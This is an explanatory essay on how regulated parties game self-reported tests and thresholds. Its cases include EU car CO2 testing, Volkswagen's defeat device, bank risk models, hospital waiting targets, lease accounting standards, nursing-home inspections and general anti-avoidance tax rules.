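The bunching studies mostly concern quantities that are hard to misreport, such as a bank's total assets. Under many other laws the threshold is just as clear, but the party it binds produces the reading. Carmakers supply the car and much of the data for its emissions test, large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and hospitals time their own patients. (AI developers, too, run many of the capability tests in their own safety frameworks.)

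Suppose a factory must keep its noise below 100 decibels at the fence and takes the measurement itself. It can prepare for the test by oiling its machines the day before. It can choose among the permitted methods, for example by measuring at the quietest corner of the fence. Or it can falsify the result by writing down 98 when the meter showed 105. Only the false entry breaks the law, but all three can mislead the neighbours about the noise on an ordinary working day. Oiling the machines does some lasting good if the factory continues to do it after the test.

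### How carmakers met their CO2 limits

In 2009 the European Union set binding limits on the carbon dioxide (CO2) that new cars emit, with penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them. The target for the average new car was 130 grams per kilometre by 2015. Officials took each model's emissions from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle, which was not designed to measure CO2.

According to *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015), the test began on an outdoor track, where a driver took the car up to about 120 km/h, put it in neutral and let it coast. How quickly it slowed showed how much air drag and rolling resistance it had to overcome. In the laboratory, technicians then set rollers to reproduce that resistance and measured the car's emissions as it ran through a fixed driving cycle on them with the air conditioning off.

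The maker had a lot of choice at both stages. On the track, it could choose the tyres, the surface, the weather and how it prepared the car. In the laboratory, it could decide how long to run the car in and how fully to charge the battery, use special driving techniques, and exploit the permitted error in the instruments. It could also fit early parts that differed from those in the cars it sold.

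Each choice might lower the reading only slightly, but the effects multiply. Suppose a car emits 150 g/km on the road, and five choices each take 4 per cent off the reading. The official figure is then 150 × 0.96⁵, or about 122 g/km, which is below 130. The car's road emissions are 23 per cent higher than that figure. With ten such choices, the official figure is about 100 g/km, and road emissions are 50 per cent higher.

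### The gap between laboratory and road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked this gap since 2012 with fuel records from drivers, company fleets and motoring magazines. A later edition of *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) used records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries and found that cars on the road emitted about 8 per cent more than their official figures in 2001 and 39 per cent more in 2017. Estimates differ by a few points between editions, and the 2017 edition gave 9 per cent for 2001 and 42 per cent for 2016. Between 2001 and 2017, official emissions fell by 30 per cent, from 170 to 119 g/km, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 10 per cent.

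Aggressive driving doesn't explain the growth in the gap. In 2014, even German drivers who described their style as economical emitted 29 per cent more than the official figures, and the gap had grown for every style of driving. Falling official figures make any fixed difference larger as a percentage, but this effect is too small to explain the growth. Tietge and colleagues calculate that if cars had kept emitting 15 g/km more than their official values, the overall gap among these German drivers would have grown from 8 to 12 per cent by 2014, but it reached 37 per cent.

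The gap also tended to jump when a maker redesigned a model, which suggests that makers were getting better at the test. More direct evidence comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO (2016), which had cars retested independently under the same procedure. The results were generally 20 g/km above the values makers had declared. That difference does not include any advantage makers had gained on the track.

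For 2014, the ICCT and a consultancy estimated that choices in the laboratory explained more than half of the gap and choices on the track about a quarter. These shares rest partly on expert judgment, and a later estimate put the track's share at more than a third. Most of the remainder came from equipment that the test ignored, such as air conditioning, and from technology that saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. An example of such technology is the stop-start system, which turns off the engine when the car is stationary. Fitting one isn't manipulation, though the test may have encouraged carmakers to choose it over something more useful to drivers.

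### Who gained and who lost

Makers that reported realistic figures had to spend more on technology to meet the same target. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that a policy of this kind roughly triples what a single firm gains from gaming when all its competitors are honest.

Buyers may have gained too. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) weigh the harm from misleading labels against the lower prices that gaming makes possible. Suppose, to use invented figures, that meeting the target honestly would add 1,500 euros to the price of a car and save its buyer 900 euros in fuel. If the maker games the test instead and passes on the whole saving, the buyer is 600 euros better off than under honest compliance. If the false label also leads her to choose a car that suits her less well, costing her 200 euros, she is still 400 euros better off.

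In their simulations, the price effect was often about ten times as large as the harm from misled choices, so buyers gained overall even when the label fooled them. This holds only when the policy is strict enough that it would otherwise make buyers pay for more technology than they want. The buyers' gain also excludes the climate harm from losing the emission cuts the policy was supposed to bring. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 European countries with car taxes based on official CO2 emissions lost a total of about 10 billion euros in 2016. If the simulations are right, regulators can't count on customers to police the test, because customers often benefit from the gaming.

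### A new test and a meter in every car

The gap stopped growing after 2015, before the test changed. Makers had already met their target, so they had less reason to keep improving their results, and they may also have run out of ways to do so.

From September 2017 the EU phased in the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a more demanding driving cycle and stricter rules. Among cars registered in 2018, the gap between official and on-road emissions was 33 per cent under the old test and 8 per cent under the new one, according to an ICCT press release. The gap under the new test then began to grow, and ICCT (2024) put it at 14 per cent for 2022. Between 2018 and 2022 official emissions fell by 7.3 per cent, while on-road emissions fell by 2.3 per cent.

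Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have also had to carry a meter that records all the fuel they use and the distance they travel. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed readings from about 8 million cars.

| Year of car | Test | Road data | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | German drivers' records | 7% | Tietge and colleagues |
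| 2011 | Old | German drivers' records | 24% | Tietge and colleagues |
| 2017 | Old | German drivers' records | 37% | Tietge and colleagues |
| 2018 | New | German drivers' records | 8% | ICCT |
| 2022 | New | German drivers' records | 14% | ICCT |
| 2021 | New | Meters in cars | 18% | Díaz and colleagues |
| 2023 | New | Meters in cars | 19% | Díaz and colleagues |

The figures for 2018 onward exclude plug-in hybrids. Díaz and colleagues also revised the drivers' figures for 2021 to 2023 to 11 or 12 per cent. The revised figures are lower than the meter readings, probably because the drivers' records include few company cars.

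Manufacturers collect the published meter data during repairs or over a wireless connection, which could make the data suspect. But there is no obvious sign that manufacturers have skewed the data in their favor, because the data show a larger gap than the drivers' own records do.

The gap for plug-in hybrids is far larger. Their official emissions figure assumes a certain share of electric driving, and real drivers use the engine much more than that. According to Díaz and colleagues, the gap grew from 265 per cent for 2021 cars to 401 per cent for 2023 cars, so the 2023 cars emitted about five times their official figure. Makers can benefit from this without gaming the test, because the generous assumption is part of the rule.

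The EU revised the formula in 2025 and plans a further correction in 2027. Carmakers want that correction cancelled, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (2026). New Energy World reports that an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze future corrections. The meters have made the gap hard to deny, so the dispute is now about whether the official figure should reflect it.

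### Volkswagen's defeat device

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that software in certain Volkswagen diesel cars detected when an emissions test was under way and turned the full emissions controls on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, pollutants that harm health. American law calls such software a "defeat device" and prohibits it. The EPA says about 590,000 cars in the United States had it, and the Congressional Research Service puts the reported worldwide total at 11 million.

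Nobody had to alter a number, because the instruments correctly recorded what came out of the exhaust. They also did so when a maker tested a car on low-resistance tyres, but the procedure left the choice of tyres open, and a maker could admit to it. Volkswagen had to keep its software secret, and no legal opinion of the kind McBarnet describes could have protected it. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says the company agreed to plead guilty to lying to regulators about whether the cars complied, destroying documents and using false statements to import cars.

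A stricter laboratory test wouldn't necessarily have exposed the software, because the emissions controls worked in the laboratory. The EU now also requires road tests of nitrogen oxide emissions.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

From 2007, German banks could choose between a traditional capital rule and one that relied on their own risk models. Under the second, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula fixed by regulators converts the estimate into a capital requirement. The bank needs less capital if its estimate is lower.

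Inspectors can catch a carmaker more easily than a bank, because they can retest a car but not a loan. A loan will probably be repaid whether its chance of default is 2 per cent or 3 per cent. An error in the bank's estimate shows up only across many loans, after some have defaulted.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the default rates banks had estimated for their loans with the actual rates. The estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans made under the model-based rule also had higher default and loss rates than loans made outside it.

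In the version published in 2022, Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. An unexpectedly bad economy could also lead banks to underestimate risk without any gaming, but it doesn't by itself explain that pattern. They also found that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

The results don't show how the banks arrived at their estimates. Someone building a model has to decide which past loans to use and how to group borrowers, and can usually defend the choice that gives the lower estimate. Someone else may submit an estimate they know is wrong. The defaults look the same in both cases, so a regulator may find it easier to correct the estimates than to prove misconduct.

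Behn and colleagues favour simpler and more transparent rules, which would give banks fewer choices. But a simple rule treats some safe loans and some risky ones alike, and the models were meant to correct this over- and under-inclusion.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

In the 2000s, English emergency departments had to see patients within four hours of arrival. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the wider system as one of targets with "an element of terror".

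A hospital under pressure to meet a four-hour waiting target could bring in more doctors, but it could also start the clock late or stop it by moving a patient to another room. Lean Blog's *Gaming the System* (2008), relaying a BBC report, gives the example of a patient who has waited 3 hours and 58 minutes. Staff have a strong reason to act before that patient reaches four hours, but the target gives them no reason to hurry for someone who has already waited four and a half.

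The evidence on English targets is mixed. By 2002 hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE's *Improving public services*. The two countries had broadly similar funding and goals but governed their hospitals differently, which gives some reason to think that pressure from targets worked. But work at the English health inspectorate suggested that hospitals and ambulance services were gaming their ratings, so some of the reported improvement may have come from gaming. This evidence is about hospital waits and ratings in general, so it supports the four-hour target only indirectly.

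Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets assumes that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* adds that when a hospital reports success, outsiders can't tell whether all is well or the hospital has done badly at something nobody measured.

### Who picks the sample

Independent testing works less well if the regulated party still chooses what to test. A carmaker keeps much of its advantage if it hands an outside laboratory a specially prepared car. Tietge and colleagues therefore recommended in 2015 that independent bodies test production cars chosen at random. EU law now requires national authorities to check official CO2 values on cars already in use, as the European Commission notes in its first report on the meter data.

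Random checks could help with hospitals too. If auditors used the hospital's camera footage to time patients, and chose which weeks to check afterwards, managers couldn't bring in extra staff for those weeks alone. Managers could still neglect whatever the auditors didn't time.

Field data are the hardest to prepare for, but they mix the product's performance with the way people use it. A fast driver burns more fuel than the test predicts, and a recession causes more defaults than a sound model forecasts. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by watching how the gap between test and field results changes instead of penalising its level. The EU is considering a version of this for cars. The Commission must assess by the end of 2026 whether it can adjust each maker's official performance from 2030 to stop the gap from growing.

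Restricting the permitted methods had the largest measured effect. The new car test cut the gap by about three-quarters among cars of the same year. In 2015 the ICCT predicted that carmakers would find new loopholes and that the gap would return to about 31 per cent by 2025. The gap has grown, but it was only 19 per cent for 2023 cars, based on readings from the meters.

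## Are vague standards harder to game?

A regulator that has seen people game its threshold may want to replace the number with a statement of its aim. To test whether this works, researchers need to compare similar behavior under both approaches. Accounting is a good place to do this because some accounting standards set numerical tests while others require judgment, and auditors see what companies do under each.

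### What auditors remembered

For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (2002), Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms about clients who seemed to be using accounting choices to report the profit they wanted, a practice called earnings management. The auditors described 515 attempts.

Nelson and colleagues found that managers tended to structure a transaction around the standard when it was precise, and to leave the transaction alone and rely on a convenient judgment when it was imprecise. Auditors were also less likely to demand a correction in these two situations.

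Imprecise standards were especially useful to managers who wanted to report less profit now. For example, a manager who has to estimate how many customers won't pay can set aside too much for bad debts in a good year, then add the excess back to profit in a bad one. The standard gives no figure that would prove her wrong. Auditors were tougher on small clients and on attempts to raise the current year's profit, which were more common than attempts to lower it.

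All the auditors worked for one firm, and they could only describe attempts they had noticed. The survey is good evidence that the method of gaming changes with the wording of the standard. It can't show which wording leads to more gaming, because nobody counted the transactions in which managers didn't try to game the standard.

### A lease just under 90 per cent

Leases allow a closer comparison. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life is in much the same position as one that borrows money to buy it. For decades, accounting standards therefore treated some leases, called capital or finance leases, as purchases. The company put the machine and a matching debt on its balance sheet. Other leases, called operating leases, counted as ordinary rentals, and the debt stayed off the balance sheet.

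American standards set numerical thresholds for classifying leases. A lease was a capital lease if it lasted at least 75 per cent of the machine's expected life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90 per cent of the machine's value. Other tests included whether the company would own the machine at the end of the lease.

Suppose a machine is worth 1,000,000 and should last ten years. A company leases it for seven years, which is 70 per cent of its life, and pays at the end of each year. With interest at 8 per cent, seven payments of 173,000 are worth about 901,000 today, so this is a capital lease. If the payments are 172,000, they are worth about 895,000, and it is an operating lease. Cutting the rent by 1,000 a year therefore removes a debt of about 900,000 from the balance sheet. The company could also keep the rent at 173,000 and estimate its borrowing rate at 9 per cent,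 in which case the payments would be worth about 871,000 and the lease would again be an operating lease.

The international standard on leases, IAS 17, relied more on judgment. It classified a lease as a finance lease if the lease passed substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership to the company using the asset. But it also listed signs of a finance lease, such as a transfer of ownership at the end. Wynder, Baxter and Laing (2012) say that many of these signs were added to catch leases that companies had structured to avoid the classification. So companies worked around the vaguer standard too, and it became more detailed as a result.

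### The same lease under two standards

*Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a 2019 research paper, says managers tend to use precise rules to structure transactions in their own interest. Supporters of bright lines expected them to reduce earnings management by leaving managers less to judge, but the paper says the evidence doesn't support this.

The best-known experiment is by Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*. According to Brattle's *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), nearly 100 American financial reporting executives decided how to report hypothetical leases, and they were less inclined to keep debt off the balance sheet under a standard based on principles than under one based on rules.

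Brattle suggests that fear of litigation may explain the result. If shareholders sue, an executive who kept a lease at 89 per cent can point to the number, but without one she has to defend her own judgment about how to classify the lease. If so, a vague standard should work less well in countries where shareholders rarely sue and regulators rarely ask questions.

*Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation* reports a similar experiment with 96 accounting students. Students with a motive to report aggressively did so more under rules than under principles. In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) gave experienced financial managers an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet, and studied the type of auditor together with the type of standard. Studying both makes sense because a vague standard constrains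 a manager only if she expects someone to challenge her reading of it.

Evidence from real companies is divided. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) compared matched companies from the Fortune Global 500, some using American standards and some using international ones. The companies' leases from 2007 to 2009 showed a pattern consistent with the executives' answers. But *The standard-setters’ toolkit* studied retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US over a period when Australia and the UK adopted international standards. It found that neither stating a principle nor leaving out the bright lines made much difference to how many leases companies treated as capital leases.

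The null result deserves more weight because it is closer to what a lawmaker would want to know. Matched companies can still differ in their courts, regulators and auditors, while a change of standard in one country holds more of these things steady. The experiments are also limited because they asked executives how to report a lease whose terms were already fixed, whereas a real company can negotiate the terms. A company that drafted its leases with 90 per cent in mind had little reason to redraft them when the number disappeared, and its auditor may have kept using the number as a rule of thumb.

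### Removing the reward

Standard-setters eventually stopped trying to improve the test that separated the two kinds of lease, and instead required companies to put nearly all leases of more than 12 months on the balance sheet, whatever share of the asset's value the payments cover. The international and American boards made leases a joint priority in July 2006 and, according to Wynder and colleagues, hoped to finish in 2011. They issued the new standards in 2016.

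In the earlier example, the company that pays 172,000 a year now reports a debt of about 895,000, and one that pays 173,000 reports about 901,000. The difference is about 5,000, whereas before it was the whole debt. American standards still divide leases into two classes for reporting expenses, but both classes appear on the balance sheet, so companies gain much less from staying at 89 per cent.

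Like the sliding scale for hostels, this removed the jump. A company still has reason to limit a lease to 12 months, or to argue that its contract is for a service and not a lease. But with a short lease, the company gives up the certainty of having the machine in the second year.

### When the rule names the act

Experiments outside accounting seem at first to favor specific rules. Across five studies, *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) found that people behaved ethically more often under specific rules than under general ones, because specific rules made it harder to excuse their own misconduct. The results ruled out two other explanations, that people feared being caught or couldn't see how the general rule applied.

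Suppose an employer forbids staff to accept wine from suppliers. An employee who is offered a bottle can't easily tell herself that accepting it is allowed. If the employer only tells staff to avoid conflicts of interest, she can decide that one bottle won't influence her.

The specific rule's advantage disappeared when people faced a decision that the rule didn't mention. In the example, the ban on wine doesn't stop an employee from accepting a cheap holiday. The effect of a general rule depended less on which act people were considering.

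This largely reconciles the experiments with the accounting evidence. Mulder and colleagues found that a specific rule helped in decisions the rule named. A company with a good lawyer can usually arrange to do something the rule doesn't name, as the British employers did when they switched from shares to fine wine. So a specific rule is a good choice when people can't easily change what they are doing, or wouldn't think of trying, and a poor one when they can pay someone to redesign the transaction.

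An ordinary person under a general rule has to persuade only herself that her conduct is acceptable, while a finance director under a general standard may have to persuade an auditor, a regulator and perhaps a court. Vagueness is therefore likely to be more comfortable for people who answer only to themselves.

Adding a general rule to a specific one brought no extra benefit. Mulder and colleagues suggest that people may interpret the general rule in light of the specific one, so an employee who reads "avoid conflicts of interest, and do not accept wine" may conclude that the whole instruction is about wine. Hybrid designs that combine general and specific rules may have the same problem, though nobody in these studies faced a court that could apply the general rule to them afterwards.

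### Thirty-one standards and more than five hundred

A common objection to vague standards is that officials will apply them inconsistently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected to find this when they began comparing nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States (*The Politics of Legalism*, 1995). Australia had introduced 31 broad standards in 1987, including one on residents' dignity and one on a "homelike environment". American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and state rules often took the total above a thousand.

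To test the Australian standards, an experienced nurse inspected 50 homes at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team didn't discuss the standards during the visit, and each gave the home one of three ratings on every standard. They gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes. The reliability of the total score was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

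American results looked far worse. In a study of 20 homes in Wisconsin, state and federal teams recorded 437 deficiencies between them but agreed on only 8 per cent. A study in Tennessee found 25 per cent agreement, and one covering three states found 58 per cent.

However, the Australian figure counts every rating, including those where both sides thought the home was fine, while the American figures count only deficiencies. If the Wisconsin teams checked 500 standards in each of 20 homes, they made 10,000 comparisons and disagreed on about 400, which is 96 per cent agreement by the Australian method. The federal team in Wisconsin also came about a month after the state team, whereas the teams in the three-state study visited together, as the Australians did. So 58 per cent is the fairest American figure for comparison.

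The Australian result still holds up fairly well. Fewer than half the homes passed 12 of the 31 standards, so the inspectors couldn't have agreed so often by passing everyone. They also agreed about failures as often as about passes. Evidence from the United States supports the result too. Professional raters in Wisconsin, using a simple measure of care with 11 criteria, reached a reliability of 0.78 in a pilot study. Their scores had almost no relation to the number of deficiencies government inspectors found.

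Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries and concluded that American inspectors had too much to check. Inspectors forgot some standards. Whether they checked others depended on who was on the team, so a pharmacist found problems with drugs and a nurse found problems with nursing. One inspector said the team repeatedly used about a tenth of the state's regulations. When inspectors found bad care, they looked for a regulation to record it under and could often choose between a serious one and a trivial one. The detailed regulations therefore gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had added the detail to limit it.

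Detail also made the inspections easier to prepare for. If inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count. Managers showed the researchers how they kept records to match the inspectors' checklists. One said, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Australian inspectors had no fixed checklist and asked residents what they thought of the home, so managers had less to prepare for and more reason to improve what residents cared about.

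This evidence comes from observation and interviews, not from a count of how often homes gamed each system. The Australian standards were also less vague in practice than they look on paper. About 93 per cent of the country's directors of nursing had attended a course on them, and when 410 directors rated their own homes, they matched the inspectors' ratings 92 per cent of the time on average. This shared understanding made the standards partly rule-like, in Kaplow's terms. It may not have extended across states, however, since the nurse and the team came from the same state and the researchers suspected serious inconsistency between states.

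### A principle that regulators hardly used

The Australian inspectors visited homes regularly and rated every standard. British accounting regulators in the 1990s had broad powers too, but they seldom used them.

Britain's Accounting Standards Board wrote the standard FRS 5 after companies had exploited narrow definitions with devices such as the orphan subsidiary. It told companies to report the substance of their transactions, not only the legal form. According to McBarnet, the standard took nine years and four drafts because critics called it too vague, too uncertain and impractical. Companies wanted to know how it would apply to particular deals, so the board supplied detailed examples. Some readers then treated the examples as new rules to work around.

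An even broader principle in company law required accounts to give "a true and fair view", and directors had to depart from any specific rule that would prevent this. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, set up in 1991, enforced both requirements. If it won in court, the judge could make directors pay personally to correct the accounts. The panel announced that it would act against misleading accounts even if the company could argue that it had technically complied.

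By 2001 the panel had never used the true and fair principle in this way. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company, and had taken no case to court. When it examined companies that had relied on the true and fair principle to depart from a rule, it tended to make them follow the rule. McBarnet thinks this may have weakened the principle by suggesting that the rules came first.

A power can deter companies without being used if they fear it enough, as the theory of uncertain standards predicts. The board's chairman, David Tweedie, compared the new system to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but keeps the crowd on the edge of its seats. But companies continued to use practices that others in the field considered aggressive, so the fear can't have been strong enough to stop creative accounting.

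McBarnet gives several reasons for the panel's caution. A defeat in court could encourage other companies to copy the scheme. Even a victory could produce a judgment whose reasoning advisers could use later. A company might demand compensation for the damage to its reputation and share price. The panel's chairman called its powers "draconian", and the panel was reluctant to override something Parliament had chosen to write into the law. People could also accuse the panel of making up the law after the event.

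Some of these problems would also arise under a precise rule, but they are worse under a principle, because the regulator has to win an argument about what the deal amounted to. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, find a similar trade-off in a mathematical model. Principles lead to more relevant reports, because the benchmark can suit each project, but they are harder to enforce than a single benchmark for everyone. Low penalties therefore weaken the case for principles.

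Weak enforcement may be why British companies were bolder than the American executives in the lease experiment, though the executives were only answering questions about hypothetical leases.

### The deadlocked joint venture

Companies also found ways to argue that they had complied with the broad wording itself. When Parliament replaced the definition of a subsidiary in 1989, it wanted to cover every form of control. A parent company now had to include another business in its group accounts if it had a "participating interest" in that business and actually exercised control over it. Parliament chose not to define these words further, so that advisers would have less detail to exploit.

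Advisers responded with the deadlocked joint venture, in which two companies each took half of a new business and claimed that neither controlled it. The business then stayed off both companies' accounts, so if it borrowed 100 million, the debt appeared in neither set.

The new definition had some effect. The parent of an orphan subsidiary could do as it liked, but in a true deadlock it needs its partner's consent, and many companies wouldn't want to run a risky takeover under that constraint. If one partner has privately agreed to follow the other, however, the deadlock is only formal, and the regulator has to prove that the agreement exists.

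Some companies responded to the true and fair principle by giving the true and fair version in the notes to their accounts and leaving the main figures as the specific rules produced them. They could then say that a careful reader had all the information. But banks and analysts calculate debt ratios from the main figures, so a company could disclose everything in the notes and still stay within its borrowing limit.

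## Do general anti-avoidance clauses work?

Tax law's version of the accounting override is the general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR. Lawmakers keep the detailed rules, so that most people can look up what they owe, and add a GAAR to cancel the benefit of arrangements made to avoid tax in ways that defeat the law's purpose. Despite its name, a GAAR is a standard in Kaplow's terms.

### What an official has to show

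Most of these clauses have three elements: a benefit, a purpose of getting it, and a conflict with the law's aim. Suppose the council that requires sprinklers in hostels with 50 beds or more adds such a clause.

An owner with 80 beds has put each floor in a separate company. The council can show all three elements: she saves the cost of the sprinklers, she had no other reason for the split, and her guests sleep where they always did. A family that inherited half a building gets the same benefit, but nobody split the building to escape the rule, so the council fails on the second element. The owner who built 49 beds got a benefit and meant to get it, but the council fails on the third element because it chose to exempt hostels of that size.

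The third element is usually the hardest to prove, but a tax system needs it. Someone who pays into a pension only for the tax relief gets a tax benefit and acts for a tax purpose, which satisfies the first two elements, yet she is doing what the legislature wanted.

### Ramsay and the advisers who read it

British judges developed a catch-all long before Parliament wrote one. The *Ramsay* case of the early 1980s concerned a scheme sold by the Rossminster group, which controlled some of the companies involved. As McBarnet describes it, the taxpayer's side made two loans at 11 per cent interest. An option then raised the rate on one loan to 22 per cent and cut the other to zero. The 22 per cent loan was now worth more, so the taxpayer could sell it for what it hoped would be a tax-free profit. The buyer, a Rossminster company, resold the loan to a subsidiary on the taxpayer's side. Two liquidations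 followed, and the taxpayer claimed a loss that matched the profit.

Each step was legally genuine, but together the steps left everyone roughly where they had started. The judges looked at the steps as a whole and refused to recognise the loss. In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984) they extended this approach to a scheme that wasn't circular.

Advisers read the judgment for faults to correct, so later schemes had minuted business purposes, longer timetables and uncertain steps. The minutes added almost no burden, but a client who had to wait months between steps, with a real chance that the last one wouldn't happen, was taking a risk that the *Ramsay* taxpayer hadn't taken. The judgment therefore probably made avoidance riskier even for those who got round it.

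### Three written clauses

The United States and the United Kingdom have since enacted catch-all clauses, and Canada strengthened its existing general anti-avoidance rule in 2024. The three countries' provisions differ most in how they treat the third element.

| | United States, section 7701(o) | United Kingdom, Finance Act 2013 | Canada, section 245 as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A federal income tax benefit | A tax advantage | A tax benefit |
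| Purpose | No substantial purpose apart from federal income tax | The advantage was a main purpose | The benefit was a main purpose |
| Conflict with the law's aim | Not listed; courts disagree about the word "relevant" | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable | A misuse of the provisions used, or an abuse of the law read as a whole |
| Economic effect | The transaction fails without a meaningful change in economic position | Contrived steps may indicate abuse | A serious lack of economic substance tends to indicate abuse |
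| Penalty | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if undisclosed | 60% of the cancelled advantage | 25% of the cancelled benefit, unless disclosed |

The American clause is a statutory version of the economic substance doctrine, which courts had developed to deny tax benefits to transactions with no real effect or business purpose. Under U.S. Congress' *Codification of Economic Substance Doctrine and Penalties*, enacted in 2010, a transaction must both meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from tax, and serve a substantial purpose of the taxpayer's other than tax.

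Congress also added detailed rules to block arguments that taxpayers had used. A company can now cite a deal's expected profit to justify it only if that profit, after advisers' fees, is substantial compared with the tax benefits. It also cannot justify the deal as a way to improve its published accounts if the improvement comes from the tax saving.

The British clause is more cautious. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, an arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even if a judge thinks a scheme is unreasonable, it is not abusive if a sensible person could disagree. The taxpayer's case is also stronger if the scheme followed an established practice that the tax authority, HMRC, had accepted.

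In *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test*, Hatjantonas (2012) doubted that the draft wording would protect taxpayers as intended, given how courts had read "reasonable" elsewhere, and warned that the rule could be more intrusive than the one originally proposed.

HMRC must also put a case to an advisory panel before it applies the GAAR in the ordinary way. HMRC (2018) describes the panel's members as completely independent of HMRC. Courts must take the panel's opinion into account but aren't bound by it. International Tax Review's *Boost for HMRC after first GAAR ruling* reports that the panel's first opinion, on a way of rewarding employees through trusts, went in HMRC's favour.

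Canada moved in the opposite direction from the British drafters. Before 2024, its general anti-avoidance rule didn't apply if a taxpayer's purposes were primarily something other than tax. Now the rule can apply if tax was one of her main purposes, although the government still has to show misuse or abuse. A scheme that is half commercial and half tax-driven could have passed the old purpose test but fails the new one. The 2024 changes also added the penalty and the provision on economic substance.

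### Project Soy

The leading American case depends on the word "relevant" in the statute. The two tests apply only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and Congress told courts to decide relevance as if it had never passed the section.

Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, had a large untaxed gain on a Belgian company, and in 2018 its American arm sold its interest in that company to the group's British parent. The 2017 US tax reform had left a gap between the starting dates of two provisions, a deduction for certain dividends from foreign companies and a tax on those companies' earnings. In *Liberty Global v. US* (2023), the district court described a four-step plan, code-named Project Soy, that the company had designed with Deloitte's help to use the gap.

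Suppose, using invented figures, that the sale produces a gain of 100, which would normally be taxable. Three earlier steps inside the group create 100 of earnings in the foreign companies, so American law treats the gain as a dividend, and the deduction cancels it. The tax on foreign earnings would have covered those three steps, but it didn't yet apply to those companies.

The Treasury tried to close the gap with precise regulations that applied back to 2017, but the district court held them invalid because the Treasury had skipped the usual public consultation. The government then relied on the catch-all doctrine of economic substance and won. Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) puts the refund claim at 110 million dollars.

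Liberty Global had conceded that the first three steps failed both tests, but argued that the doctrine wasn't relevant because each step was a basic business transaction of a kind that Congress had meant to leave alone. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit court of appeals rejected this argument by two votes to one. TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the tax code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". On that reading, the word "relevant" supplies the missing third element.

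Judge Eid, who dissented, wanted a narrower test based on what courts had done before 2010. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine* explains that she would apply the doctrine only where it's disputed whether the taxpayer has done in substance what a provision requires. Some provisions require no substance, and her example was an earlier case about a taxpayer who moved money from a special export company into a retirement account. Congress had created both as ways to save tax, so it made no sense to ask what else they were for. She thought taxpayers were similarly free to choose when to sell a company.

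The full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case on 17 August 2026. The vote was nine to three, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026). Eid wrote in her dissent from the order, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), that the majority's test leaves too much to courts and the government.

Her view has support in *Patel v. Commissioner* (November 2025), where the US Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two tests. The taxpayers lost anyway, but Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) advises others to develop arguments that the doctrine isn't relevant to their transactions. Advisers are also repeating what they did after *Ramsay*. Davis Polk suggests that clients keep contemporaneous evidence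 of their business reasons, and the law firm Crowell & Moring published *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win*. Such records may be honest, but they would have helped Liberty Global only if it had had a business reason to record.

### What it costs to lose

A taxpayer whose transaction fails the economic substance test can't avoid the penalty by showing that she relied in good faith on a lawyer's advice. This strict liability removes much of what McBarnet called fraud insurance, although failing the test is still not a criminal conviction.

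A general anti-avoidance clause doesn't necessarily make avoidance unprofitable, even if it carries a penalty. Suppose a scheme saves 100 in tax and costs 10 to set up. If the scheme fails, the taxpayer repays the 100 and owes the penalty. Ignoring interest and legal costs, she still gains on average if the chance that the authority challenges her and wins is low enough.

| Penalty | The scheme pays if the chance of losing is below |
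|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 20% of the tax | 75% |
| 40% of the tax | 64% |

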